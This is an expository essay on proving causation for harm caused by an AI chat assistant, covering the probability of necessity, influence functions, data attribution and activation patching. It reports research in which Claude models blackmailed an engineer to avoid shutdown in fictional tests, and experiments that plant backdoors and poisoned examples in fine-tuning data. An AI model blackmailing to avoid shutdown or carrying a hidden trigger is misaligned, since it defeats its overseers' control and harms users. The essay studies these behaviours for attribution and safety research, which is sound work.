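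But Mr. A chose the drug for himself. Among people who made their own choice, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 people would die, or 28 of these 2,000. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1. The experiment was a poor guide to the people who chose to take the drug because terminally ill patients had avoided the drug. The numbers are contrived, but patients who choose to stop their epilepsy medicine may also differ from those who do not.

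The formula also assumes that the cause never prevents the harm in anyone. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, give the example of a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. If the medicine helped one third of the children and had no effect on the rest, half of the healthy children who took it owe their health to it. If it helped two thirds and made the other third ill, all of the healthy children who took it do. No trial can distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same child both with and without the medicine.

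If a cause can prevent harm in some people, the formula gives only the lowest possible value:

(*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁* ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − *p₀*) / *p₁*

when *p₁* is at least as large as *p₀*. For the seizure rates of 20% and 5%, the range runs from 0.75 to 1.

These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives lung cancer rates of 4.51% for smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone and 0.67% for asbestos alone. For someone exposed to both, the formula gives smoking a score of 0.85 and asbestos 0.79.

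### The doubling of risk

This formula is equivalent to the courts' fraction (*R* − 1) / *R*, since *R* = *p₁* / *p₀*. The 1994 edition of the American *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* gave a ratio above 2 as the threshold for probable causation, and defence lawyers quickly embraced it, according to the legal blog Schachtman Law.

If there is no confounding, a ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative because the true probability may be higher than the formula gives. For the same reason, a ratio below 2 cannot disprove causation, as Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation*. A defendant who relies on a low ratio also has to show that the exposure protects nobody.

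The UK Supreme Court considered the argument in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Mrs Costello worked for 18 years at a factory that wrongfully exposed her to a small amount of asbestos, and she died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an increase of 18%, for which the formula gives a probability of causation of about 0.15. The judge dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled. As Luo and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court held the employer liable because it had materially increased the risk, which is enough under a special English rule for this disease.

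Outside that rule, the court had no objection in principle to using a doubled risk when the possible causes are alternatives, provided that the evidence is sound. It called a ratio only just above 2 a "tenuous basis" for a finding of causation, because the margin is so small and the studies may be unreliable. According to the court's press summary, epidemiological evidence alone is not a satisfactory basis for such findings.

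The judges discussed an example from an American dissent. A town has three blue cabs and one yellow cab, and a cab of unknown colour knocks somebody down. The chance that it was blue is arguably 75%, but the dissenting judge would not have held the blue company liable without evidence connecting one of its cabs to the accident, such as a dent in the right place.

### Three links in the epilepsy case

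The woman's claim holds only if the missing instruction led to the bad schedule, the schedule led her to withdraw too fast, and the fast withdrawal brought on the seizure. The rates below are invented, and the example assumes that she would not have fallen without the seizure.

| Link | Rate with the cause | Rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing instruction to ten-day schedule | 30% | 4% | 0.87 |
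| Ten-day schedule to fast withdrawal | 50% | 15% | 0.70 |
| Fast withdrawal to seizure | 20% | 5% | 0.75 |

Dawid and colleagues prove that these probabilities multiply if the links form the only path, the investigator has observed each event along it, and no hidden factor connects the links:

0.867 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.455

Each link is more likely than not, so a court that considered them separately would find for the woman on all three. But the probability that all three hold is below one half, so on these figures the missing instruction probably made no difference to her injury. Three equally strong links would each need a probability of about 0.79 to bring the product up to one half.

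Evidence about the events between the chat and the seizure greatly changes the probability of necessity. If the pharmacy had kept no copy of the chat and nobody knew how the woman had taken her tablets, an expert could compare only the overall seizure rates of customers who ask this question, which would be 8.8% without the instruction and 7.5% with it. The ratio would be 1.18, the same as Mrs Costello's, and the probability of necessity would be 0.15. A copy of the chat showing the ten-day schedule raises that probability to 0.36, and evidence that the woman followed the schedule raises it to 0.455.

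Some facts about what happened between a suspected cause and the harm are more useful than others. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, 121 dominoes stand in a row, and the fall of each raises its neighbour's chance of falling from 0.005 to 0.995. Somebody knocks over the first, and the last is later found lying down. The probability that the first fall caused the last is at least 0.461. Learning that the second domino fell raises this minimum only to 0.463, since we already expected it to fall. Learning that the middle one fell raises it to 0.501. If any domino is still standing, the minimum drops to zero. In the epilepsy case, where the causes never prevent their effects, a saved chat containing a safe three-month schedule would defeat the claim that the missing instruction caused the seizure by producing an unsafe schedule.

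The figure of 0.455 depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, the omitted instruction would have sent the woman to a pharmacist, who might have talked her out of a fast withdrawal that she was already planning. The omission could then have caused her injury even if the assistant's schedule did not change her mind, and 0.455 would be too low.

The links may also be correlated. A customer who insists that she wants to stop quickly may be more likely to get a fast schedule despite the instruction, and also more likely to stop quickly whatever the assistant recommends. Both links would then tend to fail for the same customers, so the chance that both hold would be higher than the product of their scores. If we know only the three scores, the probability that the whole chain holds could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.70.

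Finally, an instruction meant to prevent bad schedules might occasionally produce one, because any change to the context can alter the answer. If each cause could sometimes prevent its effect, 0.455 would be only a minimum, and the true value could be as high as 1.

### Objections and replies

An opposing lawyer could object that the expert has assumed what she needed to prove. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a counterfactual's value would change if the equations, or the map of which variables affect which, were different. The court does not start with a correct model of a chat assistant and a patient.

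Investigators can avoid writing the equations for the software by hand. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for cases in which several AI agents act together. The system records the model versions, the sampling settings and every tool's responses. After an incident, investigators replay the events without one agent's action and see whether the harm still occurs. If the agents can replace one another, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so investigators also hold selected events at their recorded values, as the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition allows.

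This is a good answer for the link from the instruction to the schedule, provided the pharmacy kept the records. But nobody can repeat what happened to the woman under different conditions, so the other two links still depend on studies and testimony. An ordinary but-for argument has the same weakness, but the equations state their assumptions explicitly, so the other side can challenge them.

The result also depends on the alternative the expert chooses. Dawid and colleagues point out that someone who had not taken two aspirins might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. If a vaguer safety instruction would have left the bad schedule in 12% of answers instead of 4%, the first link would be 0.60 and the chain 0.315. Or suppose that without the schedule the woman would have kept taking her tablets, with a seizure risk of 2% instead of 5%. The last link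 would then rise to 0.90 and the chain to 0.546, so she would win.

The law narrows this choice because the court removes only the careless part of the conduct, but that can still leave several careful instructions to choose from. The result therefore depends on what the claimant says was wrong. If she could base her claim on the bad answer itself rather than the missing instruction, she would not need to prove the first link. The remaining two links give 0.525, which is just enough.

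A more basic objection is that a rate for a population may not settle what happened to one person. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a treatment doubles the recovery rate, from 18% to 36%, so the probability that it caused a particular recovery is at least 0.5. But that figure describes neither half of the patients well. Half have a trait that makes the treatment work much better, and their recovery rate rises from 12% to 60%, which gives a minimum of 0.8. Among the others, the treatment lowers the rate from 24% to 12%, and the minimum is zero.

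The best reply is to use facts about the person, such as the woman's two years without a seizure and the timing on the eighth day. More detail helps only while there are enough similar patients to study, and even excellent data may leave a wide range for the probability of causation. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best evidence puts that probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Since the claimant has to prove her case, she may lose on such a range, even though most of it lies above one half.

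## Tracing an output to training data

Suppose the woman's lawyers suspect that the assistant learned its ten-day schedule from forum posts about quitting epilepsy medicine. They need to know whether the assistant would have recommended ten days if the developer had left those posts out of the training text. Researchers try to answer this kind of but-for question with training data attribution.

### Retraining without one example

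The most direct test is to remove a post, retrain the model from scratch and ask both versions the same question. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes it as the conceptual gold standard, and many faster methods are designed to predict its result.

The test takes an enormous amount of computation on large models. Testing one post on GPT-3 would take about as much as pre-training GPT-3 did. Ranking every document this way would take a separate training run for each one.

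A single comparison is not enough either. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so the same data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues emphasise in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025). If the retrained assistant recommends ten weeks, the reason may be the new random order rather than the missing post. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices, and average the results. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a check of this kind for only 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a language model from 2019. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

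### The influence function

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

Write *θ* for the model's parameters and ℓ(*z*, *θ*) for the loss on a training example *z*, which measures how badly the model predicts that example. Training looks for the *θ* that makes the average loss L(*θ*) over all *n* examples as small as possible. Now give one example a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises

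L(*θ*) + *ε* ℓ(*z*, *θ*)

At the minimum the slope is zero:

∇L(*θ*) + *ε* ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists the slope with respect to each parameter. A change in *ε* moves the minimum, so *θ* depends on *ε*. Differentiating the equation at *ε* = 0 gives

H (d*θ*/d*ε*) + ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*) = 0, and therefore d*θ*/d*ε* = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the average loss in each direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the parameters a long way, so the formula divides by the curvature.

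Finally, let B(*θ*) be the behaviour to explain, such as the probability that the model continues "reduce the dose over ten" with "days". Its rate of change is ∇B(*θ*)ᵀ (d*θ*/d*ε*). Each example has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing one means setting *ε* = −1/*n*:

change in B after removal ≈ (1/*n*) ∇B(*θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ*)

A model with one parameter illustrates the formula. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and its parameter *θ* is the single number that best represents them. If the loss on a number *x* is ½(*θ* − *x*)², the best value of *θ* is the mean, which is 10. Without the 30, it would be 5.

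Retraining without 30 gives exactly 5, the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the formula, the gradient at 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, the curvature is 1, and B is *θ*. The predicted change is −20/5 = −4, so the formula predicts 6.

The prediction is wrong by 1 because the formula follows a straight line from the point where all five numbers count equally. The true path bends, since the remaining numbers matter more as the weight of the 30 shrinks. In this example the exact change is the gradient divided by *n* − 1, while the formula divides it by *n*. The difference would be trivial with a million numbers, but applying the formula to language models raises more serious problems.

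### Two examples that are each enough

We can change the data to 2, 4, 6, 30 and 30, and suppose that the model causes harm whenever its number exceeds 7. The mean is 14.4. If we remove either 30, the mean is 10.5 and the harm still happens. If we remove both, the mean is 4 and it does not. Leave-one-out retraining would show that neither 30 made a difference to the harm, although the two together did. The but-for test fails in the same way for the merging fires.

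The influence formula does no better here. It predicts that removing either 30 would lower the mean by 3.12, so adding the two predictions gives a mean of 8.16 with both removed. An expert who relied on that sum would conclude that the harm would have happened without either number.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions* deals with this by adding a term for each pair of examples in a group. In tests on six dataset and model combinations, its estimates followed the results of retraining without the group much more closely than those of earlier influence methods. Pairwise terms may not be enough for forty forum posts that all support the same schedule, and an investigator still has to decide which posts belong in the group. But the group is usually the right thing to test, because widely repeated bad advice rarely depends on one document.

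### Shortcuts for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters it would contain about 3 × 10²² numbers, far too many to store. Practical methods therefore replace it with something smaller or avoid using it.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores curvature and compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the output |
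| EK-FAC | Approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller tables, then corrects their scale with another pass through the training data |
| TRAK | Shortens each gradient by random projection and estimates curvature from the shortened versions |
| TracIn | Adds up gradient similarities at several points saved during training |
| SOURCE | Estimates how a change early in training carries through the later updates |

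TracIn and SOURCE are trajectory methods, because they follow the course of training instead of examining only the finished model.

Even an exact Hessian would not make the formula exact for a language model. The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train neural networks that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Engineers can adjust the Hessian so that the calculation works, but the adjustment changes what they are estimating. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reports that Bae and others found that practical influence calculations can track a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining. Roughly, they estimate how the finished model would respond if it had to stay close to its present state. That estimate may help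 an engineer repair the model, but a court wants to know what a model trained without the post would have done.

Influence functions have a better theoretical basis than this history suggests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive them as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss has one simple valley. This supports the formula mathematically, but its accuracy for a particular model still has to be tested.

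### Different questions, different rankings

Experts who use different attribution methods often rank the same documents differently. It is natural to assume that at least one of them has made a poor approximation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that both can be exactly right, because they may be answering different questions. On their account, an influence score has no definite meaning until the investigator specifies three things:

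- **The behaviour.** An expert could measure the probability of "days", the lead of "days" over "weeks", or the average loss over the whole answer.
- **The intervention.** The expert could remove a forum post altogether or reduce its weight slightly.
- **The retraining process.** The expert could train a new model from the beginning, find the nearest new minimum, or take one further training step from the finished model.

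Li and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures, which has a single best solution, so they could compute the effects accurately. They changed one choice at a time. The rankings of the training pictures were very different when they measured the classifier's raw score for the right answer instead of its loss. Removing pictures also gave different rankings from increasing their weight. The ranking for a single training step barely correlated with the ranking for a small reweighting followed by full re-optimisation.

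The choice of behaviour mattered just as much for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, on science questions, some with wrong answers and some with explanations that belonged to other questions. They scored each method by its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the share of corrupted examples for a random one. Methods that measured the model's answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers. Methods that measured its explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13 on that task, but did better at finding the mismatched explanations.

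In the epilepsy case, the dangerous part of the answer is the length of the schedule. Most of the other words are polite and harmless, so an expert who averages over all of them may trace the source of the assistant's tone instead. The expert should estimate how likely an unsafe schedule would be if the model were fully retrained with the posts removed entirely, because this comes closest to the question the court asks.

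Someone acting in bad faith could also choose the method that supports the influence they want to claim, even when other methods give negative results, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns. A judge could reduce this risk by requiring each expert to state the behaviour, the intervention and the retraining process before calculating any scores, and to disclose the results of every method they tried.

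### Tests with known sources

To test attribution methods, researchers need cases where they already know the source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, created such cases by inventing facts. They fine-tuned a model with about 4 billion parameters on documents about made-up functions, each with its own fixed output, and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. No other text contained these facts, so the model could have learned them only from those documents.

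Each test question concerned one fact, which *N* documents taught in different words. A method's recall is the fraction of those *N* documents that it ranked among its top *N*. When the number of documents per function rose from one to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. No gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32 on the sorting rules.

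These results suggest that the ten-day schedule would be hard to trace, because the advice appears in forty forum posts and the methods were unreliable on repeated information.

Yu and colleagues found a large part of the cause. The evidence in a document lay in a few tokens, but the usual methods averaged over the whole text, so irrelevant words drowned it out. The standard loss made this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the standard loss is −log *p*, and its gradient is related to that of another measure, the negative log-odds −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], as follows:

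gradient of the standard loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When the model is 99% sure of a token, the standard gradient is a hundredth the size of the gradient of the negative log-odds. A fact the model has learned thoroughly therefore contributes almost nothing to the standard calculation. The researchers switched to the negative log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, these two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

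High recall shows that a method finds the documents that state a fact. To test whether those documents mattered to the model, the researchers also removed the top-ranked ones from another collection of facts and retrained. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original rankings and by 40% with its rankings under the new loss. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The improvement is therefore real, though the tests used single-token answers and models that had recently learned the facts in fine-tuning.

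Pre-training is harder to study. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without the sentences that taught a grammatical pattern or a fact. They selected questions that only the model trained on all the text answered correctly, and checked whether influence functions identified the removed sentences. For the easiest grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences taught that pattern. For facts, the best figure was 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

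Most of the other highly ranked sentences were somehow connected to the question. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, a sentence mentioning only Paris often ranked high. Among the top ten sentences that one method found in Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Similarly, a post about an epilepsy patient's holiday could rank high for the woman's question without mentioning how to stop a medicine. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentifying the responsible data could lead to "unwarranted blame".

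Their retraining results also show that the source of a fact is hard to isolate. They removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact the Wikipedia model had learned, and often those that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, partly because removing one name helped with other questions, for example by eliminating Warsaw as a wrong answer about the Czech capital. The models were small, but tracing facts was also difficult in larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

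The way a user asks a question can make tracing even harder. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) invented 3,537 encyclopedia articles and further trained nine language models on them. They asked each model short questions, plainly and in four disguised forms: with unrelated words replacing the real ones, inside a role-play, buried in irrelevant text, and phrased indirectly. A tracing method succeeded if it ranked a correct source in its top ten.

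The best existing search method found the source 37.3% of the time on average. A new method, trained on answers whose sources the researchers already knew, reached 52.2%. The researchers also wrote decoy articles with the same topic and style as the source but without the facts needed for the answer, so that the method would not rely on resemblance. A real investigator would seldom have thousands of answers with known sources to train a method on. Even the new method missed the source nearly half the time, although it had far fewer candidates to search than a commercial model's training data would contain.

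### Replaying the training run

A newer family of methods avoids most of the approximations. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates backwards through every step of training instead of examining the finished model. This gives the exact rate at which an output would change as the weight on each training example changes, provided that training is smooth enough for small changes in weight to have regular effects.

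To test it, they removed random portions of the training data, retrained the model, and compared its actual losses with the predicted ones. With 1% of the data removed from an image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy declined when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because the prediction is linear.

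MAGIC also comes closer to the legal question. Most attribution methods estimate how an average new model would behave if it were trained without an example. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and estimate how this particular model would have behaved without the example. Pearl's abduction step requires this, since a counterfactual about the woman's assistant should keep the random choices that actually produced it. Fixing these choices also avoids a weakness of older methods. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed.

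A result for one model can also be misleading. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many ordinary training procedures are not smooth, so a tiny change in the data can have erratic effects. Removing a post about gardening might then change "days" to "weeks" in the schedule. The gardening post would be a but-for cause of the schedule in that run, but only by coincidence, like a delay that puts a traveller on a plane that later crashes. An expert should therefore also show that the epilepsy posts make the schedule more likely across many runs.

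Tracing an output takes far more computation for pre-training than for fine-tuning. For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. If that ratio held for GPT-3, tracing one answer through pre-training would take at least 10,900 petaflop/s-days, compared with only 15 to 25 for the fine-tuning on written answers. So a developer could reasonably trace an output through fine-tuning for a single lawsuit, but hardly through pre-training.

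*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many outputs. Because differentiation is linear, one pass back through training can measure a weighted combination of outputs, and a few well-chosen combinations can approximate the separate results for every output. The method beat the available alternatives on a language model with 92 million parameters. It would be most useful to a developer with hundreds of complaints, and would save little computation in a case about one answer.

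### Harmful behaviour

Harmful behaviour is easiest to trace when it comes from a small set of distinctive training examples. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted harmful examples among ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 0.53% of the test prompts when trained without the harmful examples and to all of them when trained on the mixture. Their tracing method, RepT, combines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the direction in which that state would have to change to start the answer, and looks for training examples with a similar combination. Of the 100 examples it ranked highest for Llama-2-7B, 99.6% were harmful. The figure was 42.5% for the next-best method and 5.6% for a standard influence function.

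RepT did equally well at finding examples with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. These results are impressive, but they measure how many planted examples the method found, not how much each one contributed. Planted examples also tend to resemble one another. In the science-question experiment with Qwen3-8B, some innocent examples contained the same trigger as the poisoned ones but kept their correct answers. A method that only compared the model's internal states picked out these innocent examples about twice as often as chance would. A method based on similarity can therefore flag a document that taught the model nothing harmful.

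A developer can also prepare for tracing before anything goes wrong. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to tag a response with the dataset it came from whenever a special marker preceded the prompt. The tag appears after the response, and ordinary users, who do not type the marker, see only the response. With five datasets, one of them medical conversations, the models gave the correct tag about 96% of the time.

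If the fine-tuning firm had tagged its pharmacy conversations in this way, a tag on the woman's answer would suggest whose data to examine first. But the tag is best understood as a trained guess about origin, and it would identify only a whole dataset. The model could learn to recognise the kind of answer a dataset contains even if that dataset didn't cause the answer. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that saw only the finished responses did slightly better, at about 98%.

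DebugLM models can also refuse to answer when a developer marks a dataset as off limits. The refusal does not show how the model would have answered without that dataset. A model trained without the pharmacy conversations might have given the same ten-day schedule or a different one.

Training text can change a model's behaviour without resembling that behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research on how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, one effective training set consisted of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice improved the model's behaviour as much as 85 million tokens that imitated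 the test. In another comparison, training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to those responses cut it to 3%.

A search for training texts about blackmail would have missed the advice conversations. Training could cause harm in the same indirect way. The fine-tuning firm in the epilepsy case favoured direct answers over refusals, which might have made the assistant more likely to give a dangerous schedule even if none of the firm's conversations mentioned epilepsy. The experiments with Claude are good evidence of causation because they compared models after different training, but they concern whole sets of examples, so a court could not use them to identify which conversation mattered.

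### Matching text

The simplest way to look for the source of an answer is to search the training data for its words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data, which is trillions of tokens long. A lawyer can understand the result without any mathematics and check it by reading the two passages side by side.

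A match shows that the developer had the text and that the model could have learned from it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that whether the text influenced the answer is a separate question. The words "reduce the dose over ten days" could appear in thousands of documents, many about other medicines, and the model might still have produced them if any one of those documents had been missing. Conversely, forty posts that describe quitting "in just over a week" could have taught the model the schedule without sharing a phrase with its answer.

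Matching can still be better than influence methods at finding documents that state a fact. BM25, a standard keyword search, performed well throughout the experiment with invented functions and rules because unusual names linked each question to its source. In the study of GPT-2 models, however, keyword search found one grammatical pattern perfectly but was worse than the best influence method at finding the sentences behind facts.

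Outputs are easiest to trace when the model has memorised text verbatim. Suppose an assistant reveals a patient's name and her twelve-digit record number. If the number is random, a model not trained on it would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing it. If the number appeared in only one training document and nowhere in the context, that document was almost certainly a but-for cause of the disclosure, and the investigator can prove this without gradient-based attribution. If a thousand websites had copied the record, removing one copy would probably make no difference, so the investigator would have to consider all the copies together.

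A ten-day schedule is harder to trace to training data than a twelve-digit number. Ten is a common number, and a model can combine it with a general pattern for reducing medicines that it may have learned from safe texts. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) similarly say that string matching can trace some facts but not the style of a piece of writing.

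### What a score could prove

A claimant needs to trace the answer to the training data only if she says that somebody was careless in choosing or preparing that data. She would then have to show that the assistant would probably not have given her an unsafe schedule if the developer had, say, filtered out posts recommending sudden withdrawal. She does not need to do this if she blames only the pharmacy's missing instruction.

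Being the most influential document on a list is not enough, because the top document may still have made very little difference. What matters is the size of the effect. Let *p₁* be the probability of the unsafe answer with the posts in the training data and *p₀* the probability without them. An influence method that measures loss, −ln *p*, predicts how much the loss on that answer would rise if the developer removed the posts. If the rise is Δ, then *p₀* = *p₁* e^(−Δ), and the formula for the probability of necessity becomes

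PN = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁* = 1 − e^(−Δ)

This exceeds one half when Δ is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69, which is equivalent to the courts' doubling of risk. As before, if the posts could sometimes have prevented an unsafe answer, the figure is only a minimum.

Suppose the probability of an unsafe schedule was 0.40. If removing the highest-ranked post would lower it to 0.396, Δ and the probability of necessity are both about 0.01. That post almost certainly made no difference to the answer the woman received. If removing all forty posts would lower the probability to 0.10, Δ is about 1.39 and the probability of necessity is 0.75. A court could find that the posts as a group caused the answer, even though it could not find that any single post did.

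This calculation works only if the method correctly predicts the size of the change. In the tests, MAGIC's predictions were close to the true losses in absolute terms. TRAK's and EK-FAC's were not of the right order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same graph. A TRAK score may help rank documents, but it should not be used in the formula.

The expert also has to consider the total probability of all dangerous answers. Without the posts, the assistant might have said "two weeks" instead of "ten days", and two weeks is still much too fast. Removing the posts could therefore make "ten days" much less likely while hardly changing the danger to the woman.

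Scores are most convincing when they are used to choose what to remove before retraining. In the backdoor experiment with Qwen3-8B, the trigger produced the planted wrong answer in 80.9% of tests. The researchers then retrained the model without the 10% of examples ranked highest by the best combination of method and measurement. The rate fell to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on ordinary questions. For those examples as a group, the probability of necessity is about 0.94. The court would not have to trust the influence formula, because the evidence is the retrained model's behavior. The same experiment is realistic for a firm's fine-tuning data. For pre-training, an expert would usually have to retrain a smaller model, and the other side could reasonably object that a smaller model may learn differently.

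A low score does not by itself show that a post had no effect, which limits its value to a defendant. Each of forty similar posts could score close to zero because the other thirty-nine would have taught the model the same thing, and a method that averages over a long document can miss the few words that mattered. A developer that relies on low scores should therefore test the posts together, and it is normally the only party able to do so. Wührl and colleagues point out that attribution requires openness about training data, which commercial services do not disclose. Without a court order, the woman's expert may therefore have no data to search, score or remove.

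## Tracing an output to parts of the model

An expert who cannot get the training data may still have a copy of the model. She can then run the woman's question again with one step of the calculation changed and see whether the ten-day schedule still appears.

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mainly of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately using thousands of simple units called neurons. Both components compute numbers called activations, which change from prompt to prompt while the model's parameters stay the same.

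### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through one intermediate step. Suppose a harmful prompt produces a bad answer with probability 0.62, and a similar but harmless prompt does so with probability 0.02. We want to know how much of this difference passes through one MLP.

Write *h* for the harmful prompt and *s* for the safe one, and M(*h*) and M(*s*) for the MLP's activation on each. Let Y(*x*, *m*) be the probability of a bad answer when the model receives prompt *x* but the MLP has activation *m*. An investigator can set the activation by hand, so she can measure Y(*h*, M(*s*)), a combination that never occurs in ordinary use. If it is 0.20, then:

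- **Total effect:** Y(*h*, M(*h*)) − Y(*s*, M(*s*)) = 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60
- **Indirect effect, through the MLP:** Y(*h*, M(*h*)) − Y(*h*, M(*s*)) = 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42
- **Direct effect, by every other route:** Y(*h*, M(*s*)) − Y(*s*, M(*s*)) = 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18

The MLP carries 0.42 of the 0.60, or 70%. A "direct" effect is one that bypasses this MLP, though it may still pass through hundreds of other components.

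### Activation patching

Researchers measure the 0.20 by activation patching, which replaces an internal signal in one run of a model with the same signal from another run:

1. Choose two prompts that differ as little as possible, preferably with the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on both, record how probable the bad answer is each time, and save the activations from the harmless run.
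3. Run the harmful prompt again as far as the chosen component, and overwrite its activation with the saved one.
4. Let the rest of the model calculate as usual from the altered activation.
5. Record the new probability of the bad answer.

The investigator then repeats this for other components and other pairs of prompts.

Patching can also restore an activation to test whether it is enough to produce an answer, whereas removing one tests whether the answer needs it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands. The model completed it with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. When the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then copied activations from the clean run into the noisy one to see which of them brought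 "Seattle" back.

The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can show. Comparing the woman's question with one about vitamin tablets would identify the components that respond to the subject of epilepsy. That is of little use to a court, because the subject of her question isn't evidence that anyone was careless. A better experiment would compare the pharmacy's actual context with one that contains the missing instruction. Patching would then show which components would have carried the instruction's effect.

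### Why the shares need not add up

Components often back one another up. Suppose the investigator calls the first MLP A and also patches another, B:

| Components patched | Probability of a bad answer | Reduction | Share of the 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | | |
| A | 0.20 | 0.42 | 70% |
| B | 0.59 | 0.03 | 5% |
| A and B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 100% |

The separate shares add up to 75%, but patching both components removes the whole effect. B makes little difference until A is patched, and then accounts for the remaining 0.18. Shares can also add up to more than 100%. If the bad answer appears only when A and B both carry their harmful signals, patching either one removes the whole effect, so each has a share of 100%.

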